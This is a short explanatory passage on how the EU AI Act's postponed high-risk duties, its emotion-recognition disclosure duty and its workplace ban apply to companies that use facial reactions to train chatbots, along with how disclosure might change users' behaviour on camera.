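The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, which under the Act includes emotion recognition, among the fields affected. The duty to disclose emotion recognition was not postponed and keeps its 2 August date, according to CADE's *EU AI Act transparency obligations take effect on 2 August*. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*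 explains that this duty falls on whoever deploys the system. Under the Commission's guidelines, disclosure doesn't make a banned use legal, and Ravinote (2026) gives emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as an example.

A company could therefore read consenting customers' faces to train a chatbot, provided it told them. It probably could not use the faces of its own employees in the EU, including raters, as a training signal. Customer-service calls, one of Cowen's main examples, are harder to classify, because software that measures the whole call also measures the employee's voice.

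Required disclosure may also change how users behave on camera. The museum visitors who thought a program was learning from their faces exaggerated their expressions. Users who know that a frown will change the next answer can frown on purpose, and some will try to hide their reactions.
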